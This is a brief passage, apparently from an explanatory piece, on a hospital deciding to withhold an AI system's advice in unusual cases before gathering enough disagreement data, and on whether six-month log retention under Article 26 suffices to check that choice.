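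The hospital can act before it has collected 540 disagreements. Its best estimate is that withholding the advice in unusual cases would help slightly, and it can reverse the change if later results suggest otherwise. It will have to keep its own records to check this estimate. Article 26 will require organizations to keep a system's automatic logs for at least six months, but that may be too short to collect enough unusual cases, and the logs may not include the doctors' first answers.
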